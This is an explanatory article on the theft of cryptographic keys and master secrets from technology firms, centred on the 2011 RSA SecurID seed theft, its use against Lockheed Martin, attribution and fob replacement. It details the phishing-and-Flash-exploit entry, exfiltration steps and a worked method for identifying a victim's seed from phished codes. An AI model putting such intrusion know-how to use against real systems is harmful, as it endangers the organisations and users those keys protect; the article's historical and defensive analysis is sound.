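# Theft of Cryptographic Keys and Master Secrets from Technology Firms

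## Keys, seeds and certificates, and what a thief can do with them

A cryptographic key is a number that a computer uses in a published procedure to scramble data, unscramble it, or prove who sent it. Because the procedure is public, the protection depends on keeping the key secret. A few technology firms hold keys that thousands of other organisations depend on. Some hold the numbers used to generate the changing codes that employees type when they log in. Others hold the keys used to show that software is genuine or to confirm the identity of a cloud service's users. Each of these is a master secret, a small piece of secret data that lets its holder impersonate or unlock many other systems or users.

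Since the late 2000s, states, or groups that governments and security firms link to them, have taken or used several technology firms' cryptographic keys and master secrets. Known cases include the keys used in Stuxnet, a sabotage program discovered in 2010, the 2011 break-in at the security company RSA, and the signing key whose loss Microsoft disclosed in 2023. These cases may also hold lessons for a newer worry, the theft of an AI model's weights, which are the numbers it learns in training.

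*Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), a draft guide from the US standards agency NIST, compares a key to the combination of a safe. Even a strong safe gives no protection against a burglar who knows the combination. The guide adds that breaking into the computer that holds a key may well take less time and money than attacking the cryptography mathematically.

### Shared secrets and key pairs

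In the older arrangement, both sides hold the same number, called a shared secret. Suppose a bank and a customer's device both hold 7351. At login the bank sends a fresh number, such as 482. The device multiplies the two, gets 3,543,182, and sends back the last four digits, 3182. The bank does the same calculation and compares the results. The secret is never sent, and the bank will send a different number next time, so an old answer is useless. This simplified scheme is weak because an eavesdropper who saw 482 and 3182 could narrow the secret to two candidates, 2351 and 7351. Real systems replace the multiplication with a function that nobody knows how to reverse.

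A SecurID fob is a pocket device from RSA that shows a changing login code. The seed, a secret number inside the fob, is a shared secret of this kind, with the time of day in place of the bank's question. The drawback of a shared secret is that anyone who can check an answer can also produce one. At least two copies of the seed must exist, and the manufacturer that loads the seeds into the devices may keep a third.

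Key pairs remove that drawback. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. A private key used to make digital signatures is called a signing key, and anyone can check the signatures with the public key. The best-known algorithm for this is also called RSA, like the company. A miniature version starts from two prime numbers, 2 and 11, whose product is 22. The owner publishes 22 and 3, and keeps 7 private. (Seven works because 3 × 7 = 21, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (2 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 10.) To sign the message "4", the owner raises 4 to the seventh power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 22. The remainder, 16, is the signature. To check it, anyone can cube 16 to get 4,096, divide by 22, and find that the remainder is 4, the original message.

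A forger who knows only 22 and 3 has to find the 7, and the obvious way is to split 22 into its primes. That takes a moment, but the product in a typical signing key has 2048 bits, or about 617 decimal digits. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) describes a case between these sizes. In September 2026, Stephen Weis used Anthropic's model Claude to adapt existing factoring software, which then took ten days, and the equivalent of one graphics processor running for about 30 years, to split a single 896-bit number.

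A thief can thus compute a private key if the mathematics protecting it can be broken. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's agents cut the cost of factoring old 1024-bit RSA keys and of forging signatures under them, but keys of 2048 bits or more remained secure (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). NIST had already stopped approving 1024-bit keys for new signatures on US government data.

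### What a certificate adds, and what a signature vouches for

A public key is just a number, so anyone checking a signature needs to know whose key it is. A certificate is a short document in which a trusted authority states that a public key belongs to a given firm and gives the dates between which that statement is valid. The authority signs the certificate with its own private key, and computers come with a built-in list of the authorities they trust. A code-signing certificate ties a software maker's name to the public key that checks its signatures. A thief with an authority's private key could issue certificates in anyone's name. Barker and Barker point out that such a thief could also issue false lists of cancelled certificates.

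To sign a program, the maker's computer first uses a function to reduce it to a digest, a number of fixed length. Nobody can feasibly find two inputs that give the same digest. The computer then signs the digest. If someone later alters a single byte of the program, the digest changes and the signature no longer matches. Modern versions of Windows and macOS can check the signature when a user first runs a program, and some organisations allow only signed programs to run.

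The check establishes only that somebody with the private key signed exactly this file, not that the program is harmless or that the holder of the key is its rightful owner. *Subvert Trust Controls* (2020), an entry in the public catalogue of intruders' methods maintained by the US non-profit organisation MITRE, distinguishes malware with a fake or broken signature from malware signed with stolen material. A stolen key produces a valid signature, so closer inspection of the mathematics will not expose the theft. According to MITRE's *Obtain Capabilities* (2020), users and security tools may trust signed code more than unsigned code even when they do not know who wrote it or who issued the certificate. A stolen certificate also carries an established firm's name. Intruders who cannot steal a certificate sometimes buy one, through a front company or by posing to the issuing authority as a real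 firm whose records they have stolen.

Digital signatures are used to authenticate people as well as programs. When a user logs in to a large online service, one computer checks the password and issues a login token, a digitally signed message that confirms the user's identity to other services. Those services check the signature instead of the password before opening the account. A thief who has the signing key can therefore forge a login token for any user whose services accept that key, even if the user changes their password.

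### Scope, lifetime, custody and revocability

Scope means the number of systems that trust the secret. Barker and Barker advise designing systems so that losing one key exposes as little data as possible, for instance by giving each key to one person or a handful. They also advise using each key for only one purpose. A master secret by its nature goes against this advice, but there are ordinary commercial reasons to use one. A single key that every customer's computer already recognises is much easier to manage than ten thousand separate ones, and on most days it is just as safe.

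The damage also depends on how long the secret stays valid. The NIST draft suggests a life of about one to three years for a private signing key, and less than two for a shared secret used to prove identity. Barker and Barker call these figures rough, and base them more on the chance of a break-in than on the strength of the algorithms, because an intruder is more likely to reach a key within two years than within one. Key rotation enforces such a limit by replacing a key at intervals and no longer accepting the old one. A firm that issues a new key but still accepts the old one is no better protected against a thief who has the old one. The owner also can't simply withdraw every trace of an old key, because people may need its public half for years to check old signatures, and a checker that ignores the dates will also accept new signatures made with the old key.

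Barker and Barker warn that when staff have to carry new keys by hand, frequent changes give them more chances to expose one. The cost of frequent changes can also be "painfully high" when the holders of a very large number of keys are scattered across many places and organisations. In that case, they accept that a firm may reasonably keep its keys for longer and spend the money on guarding them.

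The safety of a key depends on how many places hold a copy and in what form. A key may sit in a file on a server, in that server's working memory, in last month's backup and on an engineer's laptop, and a thief needs only the least protected copy. The strongest common remedy is a hardware security module (HSM), a device that uses a key internally and is built never to reveal it. Other computers send it data and get back signatures. An HSM has a tamper-resistant case, often with sensors that detect odd changes in voltage or temperature and trigger the erasure of its contents. Owners still want backups in case the device breaks, and Barker and Barker require that any key leaving an HSM be encrypted. The key's protection then depends on how well the owners handle that backup.

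Finally, revocability is how easily the owner can get others to stop trusting the secret. Revoking a key or certificate means declaring it invalid before its expiry date. For certificates, the authority publishes a list of revoked ones, which each computer that checks a signature has to consult. MITRE records that the espionage group Mustang Panda has used revoked code-signing certificates on its malware, which suggests that many computers don't consult the list, or don't do so in time. Revocation can also hurt the owner's customers, because it casts doubt on every legitimate program signed with the same key unless a trusted timestamp shows that the program was signed before the theft.

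Shared secrets are harder still to withdraw. No public list covers them, so the owner must replace the secret at both ends, which can mean shipping a new device if the secret is stored inside one. Barker and Barker advise telling only the affected parties about the loss of a shared secret, so as not to encourage others to exploit it. That is sensible for a secret with two holders, but difficult when thousands of parties are affected. Replacing an encryption key protects only future messages, and a thief who recorded earlier ones can still read them with the old key.

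### Copying a key and misusing it in place

A thief who copies a key leaves the original in place, so the owner's software still installs, its customers still log in, and no failure alerts the owner to the theft. The copy is also so small that a security team watching its network for unusually large transfers will not notice it. A 128-bit seed is 16 bytes, so a million of them take up 16 megabytes. A private signing key is typically a file of one or two kilobytes. For a 2048-bit RSA key, the file holds the 256-byte product of two primes, the primes themselves, a private number about as long as the product, and a few helper values. Together these take up roughly 1.2 kilobytes, or 1.7 when stored as text. Keys for the newer elliptic-curve algorithms can be as short as 32 bytes.

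An owner who logs every access to a key may catch the thief in the act. Otherwise, the owner usually learns of the theft only when the thief uses the secret, and often from somebody else, because the thief uses it against other organisations. Those organisations also struggle to notice. The theft or purchase of a certificate mostly happens out of their sight, as MITRE observes, and what reaches them carries a valid signature. The owner can help detect a theft by recording every signature it makes, because a valid signature missing from the record means someone else has the key. Barker and Barker call an undetected compromise the worst kind, and their advice for it is mostly about limiting the damage beforehand.

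An HSM prevents a key from being copied, but it will sign whatever an authorised computer sends it. An intruder who controls that computer, or who slips code into a program shortly before its maker signs it, obtains a genuine signature without seeing the key. Intruders used the second method at SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software. MITRE records that they inserted malware into the firm's production process, and SolarWinds then signed it with its own certificate.

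Recovery depends on whether the intruder copied the key or only misused it in place. An intruder without a copy can no longer sign once the owner shuts them out, and the owner's logs should list what the key signed in the meantime, although any malicious program already in circulation keeps its valid signature. A thief with a copy can keep signing from any computer, even after being evicted from the owner's network. The owner then has to revoke or rotate the key, which works only where the systems that check signatures apply the change. An owner who cannot tell whether the key was copied has to assume it was.

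A valid signature made with a stolen key carries the victim's name and doesn't identify the thief. Investigators who attribute an intrusion to a state therefore rely on code and servers that also appeared in earlier intrusions, the choice of targets, and the intruders' working hours. Governments may also use secret intelligence, which they seldom publish. Firms, governments and researchers see different parts of this evidence and require different amounts of it before they name a country, so one may write "suspected" where another makes a formal accusation and a third disagrees. They also use different names for the same group. For example, some of the reports that MITRE files under Mustang Panda call the group Stately Taurus or BRONZE PRESIDENT in their titles.

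## How the SecurID seeds were stolen from RSA in 2011

In March 2011, intruders copied secret data about SecurID from the network of RSA, then a division of the data-storage company EMC. RSA would not say publicly what the data was, but outside analysts inferred that it included seeds. SecurID made up slightly more than half of RSA's business. According to the research firm IDC, cited in Dark Reading's *RSA breach leaves customers bracing for worst*, RSA had over 70 percent of the market for two-factor authentication, which requires two different kinds of proof to log in.

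### How a fob and a server reach the same code

A fob computes a new code from its seed and clock every 30 to 60 seconds. *The RSA SecurID Problem* (2011), an essay on the website of Columbia University's computer science department, gives the code as H(K, T), where K is the seed, T is the time and H is a fixed function. The customer's server has its own clock and a copy of every seed, so it can compute the same code.

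At login, the user types a username, the current code and usually a PIN. The server looks up the serial number of that user's fob in one database and the seed for that serial number in another. It then computes the code, compares it with what the user typed, and checks the PIN.

The seed is 128 bits long, according to *RSA compromise*, an analysis written soon after the theft by Secureworks, a security company that Sophos has since bought. That is too long to guess, and a guess at the current six-digit code has a one-in-a-million chance of being right. But anyone with a copy of the seed can write a program that shows the same codes as the fob for as long as the fob is in use.

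The PIN partly makes up for this. Users choose their own PINs when they first use their fobs, and the customer's server checks them, so a thief who took every seed from RSA would still have no PINs. However, a PIN is a short password, which a fake login page or a keylogger can capture. Sophos also notes that some installations do not require a PIN, so a username and a seed are enough. Even then, the thief gets only that user's access. ESJ's *RSA SecurID token vulnerabilities* (2011) points out that to take full control of a Pentagon system, an attacker would need the serial number and PIN of a fob belonging to someone who has full control.

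The secrecy of the function matters much less. RSA treated it as proprietary, but many of its partners knew it, and researchers had already published attacks on what they believed to be an older version. *The RSA SecurID Problem* does not treat the possibility that the thieves learned the function as a serious concern, because any newer version would be stronger.

### Why RSA still had seeds it had delivered

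RSA sent customers their copies of the seeds on CDs. Mark Diodati, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told ESJ that he had seen many of these discs lying on customers' desks. Once a customer had loaded the disc, RSA could in principle have destroyed its own copy of the seeds.

News reports at the time did not explain why RSA had not deleted the seeds. Good Enough Security's *RSA SecurID debacle why it happened* (2011), a blog post that its author labels as conjecture, suggests that RSA may never have got round to deleting them, or may have kept them as a backup for customers who lost theirs. The backup explanation makes commercial sense. A customer that loses its seed database locks out all its users at once, and not all customers keep good backups. If RSA held a copy, it could send them a new disc instead of a new shipment of fobs. But keeping copies also meant that one break-in at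 RSA could expose customers who had guarded their own perfectly.

*The RSA SecurID Problem* describes a worse arrangement, which it raises as a question for customers to ask their suppliers, not as an accusation. A manufacturer could calculate each seed from the fob's serial number and a single secret. It would then have no large database to protect, but a thief who learned the secret could recompute the seed of any fob made with it. The secret would also be hard to keep offline, because some customer would always need it, whereas stored seeds can be kept encrypted on a disconnected machine until a customer asks for them.

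### The email and the spreadsheet

The break-in began with an email about recruitment. *RSA/EMC* (Wanner, 2011) summarises an account of the attack that Uri Rivner, an RSA executive, published at the start of April 2011. The intruders targeted employees who were not especially senior, and had probably gathered information about them from social networks. Rivner later said that four people received the email (Rashid, 2011, *RSA Executive Reveals More SecurID Breach Details*). RSA's mail system put it in the junk folder, but one of the four opened it anyway.

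Outside researchers spent months looking for a copy of the phishing email. According to Mikko's *How We Found the File That Was Used to Hack RSA* (2011), Timo Hirvonen, an analyst at the Finnish security company F-Secure, found one in August by writing a tool to search the firm's tens of millions of malware samples. Somebody, most likely an employee of RSA or EMC, had uploaded the whole email to a public virus-scanning service on 19 March, and F-Secure had unknowingly held a copy since then. The email was dated 3 March and had a forged sender address at Beyond.com, a recruiting website. It was addressed to one employee and copied to three others. The subject was "2011 Recruitment plan", and a single line of text asked the reader to open the attached spreadsheet. Datamation's *RSA Hack Linked to Single Phishing Email, Says F-Secure* (2011) reported that RSA would not confirm that this email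 let the intruders in, but the attachment's name matches the one RSA had given in April.

The spreadsheet contained a small program for Adobe's Flash Player, which Excel 2007 ran automatically. The program exploited a zero-day, a flaw for which the software's maker has not yet issued a fix. Branco (2011) analysed the attack in a laboratory in *Into the Darkness*. Flash Player checked each program before running it to make sure that every instruction would receive the right kind of data. The check missed a case in which a jump to the wrong place left the program's working data in disorder. Later instructions overwrote the wrong part of memory, which let the attackers run their own code. That code wrote a file called a.exe to the disk, started it and closed Excel within about five seconds. Another version of the attack opened a second, harmless spreadsheet so that the user would mistake the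 flicker for a glitch. Branco takes this as strong evidence that the attackers had used the same method on other targets.

The file a.exe was Poison Ivy, a remote-control program that had been available since 2005. It connected to a server at mincesur.com and gave the intruders control of the employee's computer and access to every network drive the employee could open. Several security companies had already identified that domain as malicious, so RSA could have cut the connection by blocking outgoing traffic to known bad addresses.

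Mikko points out that RSA could not have protected itself by installing updates, because Adobe had not yet fixed the flaw. But a newer version of Office would have stopped the file. In *Blocking Exploit Attempts of the Recent Flash 0-Day* (2011), published the same month, Microsoft told customers that these attacks did not work against Office 2010. Office 2010 turned on a protection that stops a computer from running code stored in memory meant for data, and it opened files from email in a restricted mode. Branco found that the attack code also failed on Windows 7. He adds that the flaw still existed on these newer systems, but the attackers would have had to rewrite their code to get past the extra protection. A well-resourced group might have done so.

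Sam Curry, a senior RSA executive at the time, gives a different account of how the breach began. He says the intruders first hacked a recruitment partner with weaker defences. RSA and the partner were already exchanging spreadsheets, so the malicious one looked routine. Curry says this in *RSA Breach*, the second part of the story on Malicious Life, a podcast made by the security company Cybereason. The email that F-Secure found shows only a forged sender address, which doesn't require breaking into the partner.

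### From one computer to the SecurID data

From the employee's computer, the intruders gained access to more powerful accounts and moved on to more valuable machines. In October 2011, RSA's president, Tom Heiser, told a conference that the intruders already knew how RSA named its computers and organised its central directory of user accounts, according to eWeek's *RSA Blames SecurID Breach on Two Attacker Groups, Unnamed Country* (2011). They created user names in the company's style, which made the false accounts hard to spot.

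According to Rivner's account, as reported in *'Tricked' RSA Worker Opened Backdoor to APT Attack*, the intruders copied the data from the servers that held it to other machines inside RSA, where they gathered, compressed and encrypted it. They then sent it as password-protected archive files to a hacked computer at an outside hosting provider. Virus Bulletin's *RSA gives insight into anatomy of attack on its systems* (2011) adds that they collected the files from that computer and deleted them to hide their traces. Because the archives were encrypted, anyone inspecting the traffic would have seen only scrambled data. RSA had a tool that was supposed to stop encrypted data from leaving, but Dave Castignola, then a vice-president at the company, says it let the archives through.

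RSA detected the theft while it was happening. According to the first part of the Malicious Life podcast's account, an employee noticed a suspicious stream of outgoing data and shut down production systems to stop it, but the intruders had already copied about half of the SecurID data they were after. Art Coviello, RSA's executive chairman, credited monitoring software from NetWitness, a company that RSA's parent had bought. In *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Coviello (2011) contrasted RSA's own detection of the attack with a finding by the telecoms company Verizon that outsiders had told the victim about the breach in 86 percent of the cases it studied.

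The exact dates are uncertain. The podcast's narrator puts the discovery on the evening of Monday 14 March, but Castignola recalls servers going offline the week before and a phone call about the trouble that Monday morning. Curry heard of "an incident" even earlier, during RSA's annual conference in the week of 14 February, and believed his colleagues had contained it. That was more than two weeks before the recruitment email, so either it was a separate incident or the intruders had some way in before 3 March.

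After discovering the intruders, RSA's staff watched them instead of removing them immediately, to learn who they were and what they wanted. Curry describes about eight people, not especially skilled, who took regular lunch breaks and kept office hours almost exactly twelve hours apart from RSA's, which led the staff to believe they were in China. RSA planned to shut them out on 15 March. It then found a far more skilled group, which worked very long hours and had hacked the first group.

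RSA's leaders also spoke publicly of two groups that October, but described them as partners. Coviello said that both came from one nation state, with "one supporting the other", according to Dark Reading's *RSA pins SecurID attacks on nation state* (2011). Silicon UK's *RSA Says SecurID Was Hacked By A ‘Nation State’* describes the more visible group as a distraction that gave the stealthier one time to get in. Such a partnership is hard to reconcile with Curry's account, since partners would have little reason to hack each other. RSA has not published the evidence that might show which version is right.

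### Whether the thieves could use what they took

RSA's investigators found an encrypted container in a copy of the stolen data. They opened it and found what Castignola calls "secret material related to SecurID". The thieves could read that material only if they had also stolen the container's key. RSA did not know whether they had the key but acted as if they did.

Curry says the company changed its mind seven or eight months later. Intruders had attacked again in April, about five weeks after the theft, and had failed because RSA's systems were still shut down. The staff at first assumed the intruders had come back for the other half of the data, but in October they found evidence that the intruders had probably been looking for the key. If so, the intruders did not have it in March, and Curry concludes that the breach was "probably a non-event". RSA decided not to announce this because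 customers had by then replaced whatever they needed to, and the executives thought further news coverage would do more harm than good.

There are reasons to be cautious about this conclusion. Curry does not describe the evidence, and he has an interest in the answer as a former RSA executive and an officer of the company that makes the podcast. His account also fits poorly with RSA's testimony to Congress on 4 October 2011, in which Coviello acknowledged one case where information stolen from RSA had reportedly played a part in an attack on another organisation (the defence contractor Lockheed Martin). A container that the thieves could not open would not have helped them in that attack unless they had also taken other information about SecurID. A week later, Coviello told reporters in London that the thieves had got nothing they could use directly.

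It is also unclear whether they obtained the records showing which customer held which fobs. Secureworks listed these records among the things RSA might have lost, along with the seeds, the matching serial numbers and the source code of the server software. Its analysts advised customers to assume that all of it had been stolen.

### Matching a code to a seed

Even without the customer list, a thief with readable seeds could have worked out which seed belonged to a particular person. The calculation below is only an illustration; nobody has shown that the thieves did this.

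Estimates of the number of fobs vary. Dark Reading reported that RSA had shipped some 25 million devices, while Castignola speaks of about 80 million users. If there were 40 million fobs, a figure that also circulated at the time, their seeds would take up 640 megabytes at 16 bytes each, slightly less than a CD holds. With a million possible six-digit codes, about 40 fobs would show the same code at any given moment.

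The thief sends an employee of the target company to a fake login page, where the employee types a username, a PIN and the code 492817. The thief's computer calculates the code each of the 40 million seeds would have produced at that moment, which takes an ordinary machine well under a minute, and keeps the seeds that give 492817. These are the employee's own seed and about 40 others that match by chance. The page then displays an error message and asks for the next code. Each wrong seed has a one in a million chance of matching again, so the chance that any of the 40 does is about 1 in 25,000. The thief is almost certainly left with only the employee's seed, along with the username and PIN entered on the page.

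| Codes observed | Wrong seeds expected to match, out of 40 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 million |
| 1 | 40 |
| 2 | 0.00004 |

Clock drift makes the search slightly harder. If the thief allows for a fob that is one code fast or slow, each seed has three chances to match, and about 120 wrong seeds will match the first code. The chance that any of them also matches the second is still only about 1 in 2,800.

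A thief with only half the seeds could use the same method. About 20 wrong seeds would match the first code, but checking the second code would almost always leave either the employee's seed or nothing. If no seed matched both codes, the thief would know that this employee's seed was in the half that RSA had saved, and could try a colleague.

Five days after RSA's announcement, the blog post *More RSA SecurID Reactions* (Securology, 2011) described how an attacker could trick a user into entering several codes and compare them with codes computed in bulk from stolen seeds. Sophos makes the same point. Securology also noted that RSA was advising customers to watch for repeated failed logins and server requests for a second code. Both would be expected if someone were testing stolen seeds against real accounts, and Securology treated the advice as further evidence that the seeds had been stolen.

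### The decision to disclose

RSA's executives became certain of the theft on the morning of 16 March and met at headquarters in Bedford, Massachusetts, to decide what to do. Curry recalls that one of them suggested saying nothing, because no contract, rule or law obliged RSA to speak. Coviello swore and told them, "We are going to do the right thing." Curry says the decision took five minutes, although he thought the company was about to go out of business. RSA announced the breach at 4:01 the next afternoon. Curry says this was 21 hours after the company knew of it, while the podcast's narrator says it was about 30.

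Coviello announced the breach in an open letter, which EMC also filed with the US financial regulator. He wrote that RSA had found an "extremely sophisticated cyber attack" in progress and that the intruders had extracted information, some of it related to SecurID, but he did not mention seeds. He was confident that the information "does not enable a successful direct attack on any of our RSA SecurID customers", but said it could "reduce the effectiveness of a current two-factor authentication implementation" if used in a broader attack.

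RSA's *Required Actions for SecurID Installations*, a note to customers filed with the letter, was more urgent and called for immediate action. Its nine recommendations included stronger PINs, closer monitoring of changes to users' access rights, and a check on what help-desk staff might reveal to callers. The note did not tell customers to replace their fobs. Secureworks objected that the recommendations were ordinary good practice and did not address any new risk to companies that used SecurID. RSA also contacted 17,000 customers and partners directly.

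Customers wanted to know whether the thieves had their seeds. RSA included that question in a list of frequently asked questions but declined to answer it, saying that details could help others to attack. Securology replied that a sound design should stay secure even when everyone knows how it works, so the only thing worth hiding was the loss of the seeds. Heiser later gave another reason for RSA's silence, that it did not want the intruders to learn how much it knew about them.

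RSA defined "direct attack" narrowly. In the same list of questions, it explained that such an attack required information about the fob, the customer, the individual user and the user's PIN, some of which RSA never held. By that definition, even a thief with every seed RSA had ever made would have needed information from the customer before carrying out a direct attack. Coviello's assurance would therefore have been accurate whether the thieves had all the seeds or only a container they could not open.

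## How the stolen SecurID seeds were used, and what replacement cost

In May 2011, about two months after RSA announced the theft, intruders used a valid username and SecurID codes to log in to the network of Lockheed Martin, a US defence contractor. RSA confirmed in June that its stolen data had played a part in the intrusion, and offered new fobs to most of its customers. Several former RSA executives now say that nobody ever proved the connection.

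### The intrusion at Lockheed Martin

Much of what outsiders know about the intrusion comes from Steve Adegbite, a director of cybersecurity at Lockheed, who described it at a conference in February 2013. According to Threatpost's *How the RSA Attackers Swung and Missed at Lockheed Martin*, the intruders first broke into one of Lockheed's suppliers. They then entered Lockheed's network with the credentials of someone at a business partner, presumably the same company, including that person's SecurID code. Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* (2013) describes this step more fully.

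"We almost missed it," Adegbite said. The security team at first took the intruder for a new person in the department. The login looked normal, but the intruder repeatedly tried to open things the account had no permission to access, went after data unrelated to its owner's job, and tried to move that data out in stages. The team watched for a while to learn what the intruders wanted, then shut them out.

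Lockheed's method, the Cyber Kill Chain, divides an intrusion into seven steps: studying the target, preparing malware, delivering it, exploiting a flaw, installing the malware, controlling the infected machine and taking data. Defenders try to stop the intruder at each step rather than relying only on keeping people out. Someone with a working login can skip several of the early steps, so at Lockheed the later defences mattered most. One of them blocked even users with valid logins from data they didn't need for their work. Adegbite said the system had cost millions of dollars and made sense only for organisations that expect attackers of this kind. Many of RSA's other customers would have had nothing like it.

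Adegbite also said that Lockheed lost no information. In June 2011 the company made a slightly narrower claim, that it had prevented any compromise of customer, programme or employee personal data. Both claims come from Lockheed, which had a strong incentive to reassure the Pentagon.

In late May the technology writer Robert X. Cringely, citing a source inside a large defence contractor, first reported in a blog post that the company was replacing everyone's fobs after an intrusion. Reuters named Lockheed two days later, according to WIRED's *The Full Story of the Stunning RSA Hack Can Finally Be Told* (2021). In another open letter, published by RSA on 6 June, Coviello wrote that RSA had confirmed on 2 June that the stolen information was "an element of an attempted broader attack" on Lockheed (quoted in ITPro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks*, 2011).

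### Northrop Grumman and L-3

News reports soon named two more defence contractors, Northrop Grumman and L-3, as targets of intruders using RSA's data. The evidence for these cases is much weaker. Finextra described similar attacks on other weapons makers as rumoured, and added that Northrop had suspended all remote access to its network. Northrop might have done this because it had found intruders, or as a precaution after the news about Lockheed. Sophos said only that both firms were "widely believed" to be targets, and WIRED found that it was never clear how deeply anyone had got into either.

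In June, RSA's Coviello called the attack on Lockheed the "only confirmed use to date" of the stolen data, Infosecurity Magazine reported. Lockheed faced at least one other attempted attack at about the same time. Some security experts blamed that one on the RSA breach too, but Lockheed never confirmed the link.

### Whether the intruders used RSA's data

RSA's leaders linked the Lockheed attack to the stolen data less firmly as time passed. In June 2011 the company was "able to confirm" that the intruders had used its data. In October, Coviello told Congress that "it has been indicated" that stolen information was a factor. Ten years later, after former executives' nondisclosure agreements had expired, he told WIRED, "I don't think that Lockheed's attack was related to us at all." Curry, Castignola and Bill Duane, a senior engineer who helped run the response, also doubted the connection.

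Lockheed still partly blames RSA's breach. A source there who knew about the investigation told WIRED that the breach was "a direct contributing factor in the attack on our network". Lockheed saw the intruders entering SecurID codes in real time and checked that the affected users had not lost their fobs. After it replaced those fobs, the intruders kept trying codes from the old ones, without success.

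The codes from replaced fobs are the strongest evidence that the intruder had the seeds. Valid codes from fobs that are still in their owners' pockets rule out theft of the devices, but not theft of single codes. An intruder who controls an employee's computer can copy a code as the employee types it and use it within the minute, and the break-in at the supplier could have provided that kind of access. But once a user has switched to a new fob, nobody types the old fob's codes, so anyone still producing them must be computing them from the old seed. Lockheed was well placed to recognise such codes, since its own server could compute them.

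This shows that the intruders had seeds, but not where they got them. Lockheed kept copies on its SecurID server and perhaps on discs from RSA, and a thief who had copied those would have behaved the same way. Lockheed's investigators nevertheless blamed the breach at RSA, and RSA agreed at the time, even though admitting this was bound to alarm its customers and cost it money.

The US government reached the same conclusion. General Keith Alexander, who headed both the National Security Agency (NSA) and the military's Cyber Command, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in written testimony in March 2012 that the penetration of RSA had led to at least one US defence contractor falling victim to "actors wielding counterfeit credentials" (Alexander, 2012). Infosecurity Magazine's *Top national security official pins RSA breach on China* quotes another passage, in which he wrote that intruders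 had used what they stole to breach "some non-DoD users", which suggests more than one victim outside the Defense Department. Alexander published no evidence, and he referred loosely to stolen "certificates", which SecurID fobs do not use. But the NSA had helped investigate the break-in at RSA, so he had more than press reports to rely on.

The former executives argue mainly that RSA never established that the thieves had the full list of seeds in a readable, undamaged form, or the customer list needed to use it. Both points may be true, but they don't help RSA much, because an attack on Lockheed required only the seeds of the few people whose accounts the intruders used. The intruders didn't need the customer list either, since two codes copied from a supplier's employee would have been enough to identify that person's seed.

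A better argument is that the seeds were encrypted. If the thieves never found the key, as Curry believes, they could not have computed any codes in May. But RSA's own people disagree about what was stolen. Todd Leetham, the analyst who traced the theft, told WIRED that he found what looked like every seed RSA had stored, in one file on the hacked outside server. He typed a command to delete it, but the thieves moved it seconds before he pressed enter. WIRED also reports that when RSA prepared a customer's disc, an internet-connected server normally fetched seeds from the protected machine every 15 minutes, and the seeds were then encrypted and written to the disc. If that order is right, the seeds reached the connected server unencrypted, and the thieves were sending their own requests through that same server.

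The evidence that the intruders used RSA's seeds is clearly stronger than the denials. It includes Lockheed's direct observations, an admission by RSA that hurt the company, and a statement from an agency that had worked on the case. The denials came a decade later from people whose reputations were at stake, and they do not explain the codes from the retired fobs. But Lockheed has not published its logs, and its most important observation reached the public through an unnamed source.

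### Who stole the seeds

RSA blamed a nation state but never named it. Alexander named China at a hearing in March 2012. According to Breaking Defense, Senator Carl Levin asked him for unclassified examples of Chinese attacks, and he immediately offered RSA. He said that China had stolen some of RSA's "underlying software", and did not mention seeds. Datamation quotes him calling RSA the most recent of the "very public" cases, as opposed to thefts from defence companies that he could not discuss.

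Later reporting pointed to Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army, based on the outskirts of Shanghai. Researchers believed the unit was APT1, the security company Mandiant's name for a Chinese group that it and the *New York Times* exposed in 2013. WIRED lists RSA among APT1's dozens of targets. Mandiant was in a good position to judge, since its staff were already installing sensors at RSA when the break-in happened and stayed to help investigate. But the list of targets does not establish who took the seeds, because at least two groups were inside the network and either could have taken them.

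In 2024, the US Cyber Safety Review Board, which reviewed a 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's cloud email, cited Google as the source for a link between Storm-0558 and the group behind the RSA theft. Storm-0558 is Microsoft's name for the China-based group that carried out the email intrusion with a stolen signing key.

These statements can all be true if two groups were involved, as RSA's staff believed. One could have been APT1 and the other a forerunner of Storm-0558, both serving China, but this is a guess because none of the parties has published evidence matching a named group to either set of intruders. A "link" between groups 12 years apart could also mean something much weaker than continuity, such as one shared operator or a reused server. China's involvement is fairly well supported by the NSA's director and private investigators, but the identity of the unit that took the seeds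 is not.

### Why replacing the fobs took months

Within about a day of the discovery, Joe Tucci, EMC's chief executive, proposed replacing all of the more than 40 million fobs. RSA had far fewer than that available and had just lost the ability to make more, because Duane and a colleague had unplugged the data centre's network cables one by one to prevent further theft. This cut off the factory, the order system and the website. RSA's staff then wiped every machine the intruders had touched and some next to them. The company paused SecurID shipments while it reviewed and strengthened its systems, and for weeks it could make fobs only at a reduced rate. Rushing would have been risky because new fobs would be no safer if the thieves could copy their seeds too.

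A fob has no network connection, so RSA could not send it a new seed. Each replacement had to be manufactured, matched with a seed loaded into the customer's server and delivered to its user. Until it arrived, the customer could either keep accepting the old fob, whose seed had been stolen, or lock the user out. Lockheed locked people out for a time, reset every password, added a further check to remote logins and restored access in stages. In June a spokesperson told Dark Reading that 45,000 new fobs were in the post for employees who regularly worked remotely (Dark Reading's *RSA Offers SecurID Token Replacement For Customers In Wake Of Lockheed Hack*). International Business Times' *Lockheed Martin SecurID hack* gives about 90,000 without a source, so the spokesperson's figure is safer.

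RSA's public advice in March did not mention replacement, but David Goulden, EMC's finance chief, told investors on a July call that the company's recommendations to defence firms and related government agencies had included it (EMC's *Q2 FY2011 Earnings Call Transcript* (2011)). Lockheed already had plans to replace its fobs and accelerated them after the intrusion. If it had finished by May, the stolen seeds would have been useless there.

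At first, RSA gave its other customers advice. Nearly 90 employees spent weeks telephoning them with a script that included longer PINs, and customers often shouted at them. RSA did not extend its formal offer to all SecurID customers until June. The offer did not replace every fob, although the press widely reported that it did. EMC explained that companies using SecurID to protect corporate networks and intellectual property could have new fobs. These companies were the vast majority of customers but held only about a third of the fobs. The rest belonged to a small number of firms, such as banks, that gave them to consumers for online transactions. RSA offered those firms extra monitoring for suspicious transactions instead.

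RSA justified the split on the grounds that the thieves' motive appeared to be espionage rather than money. The split also kept replacement manageable. To replace a third of the 40 million fobs, or about 13 million, within six months, RSA would have had to make some 73,000 a day, well over Lockheed's entire order.

According to WIRED, Alexander told the Senate committee that the Defense Department had to replace every RSA fob it used.

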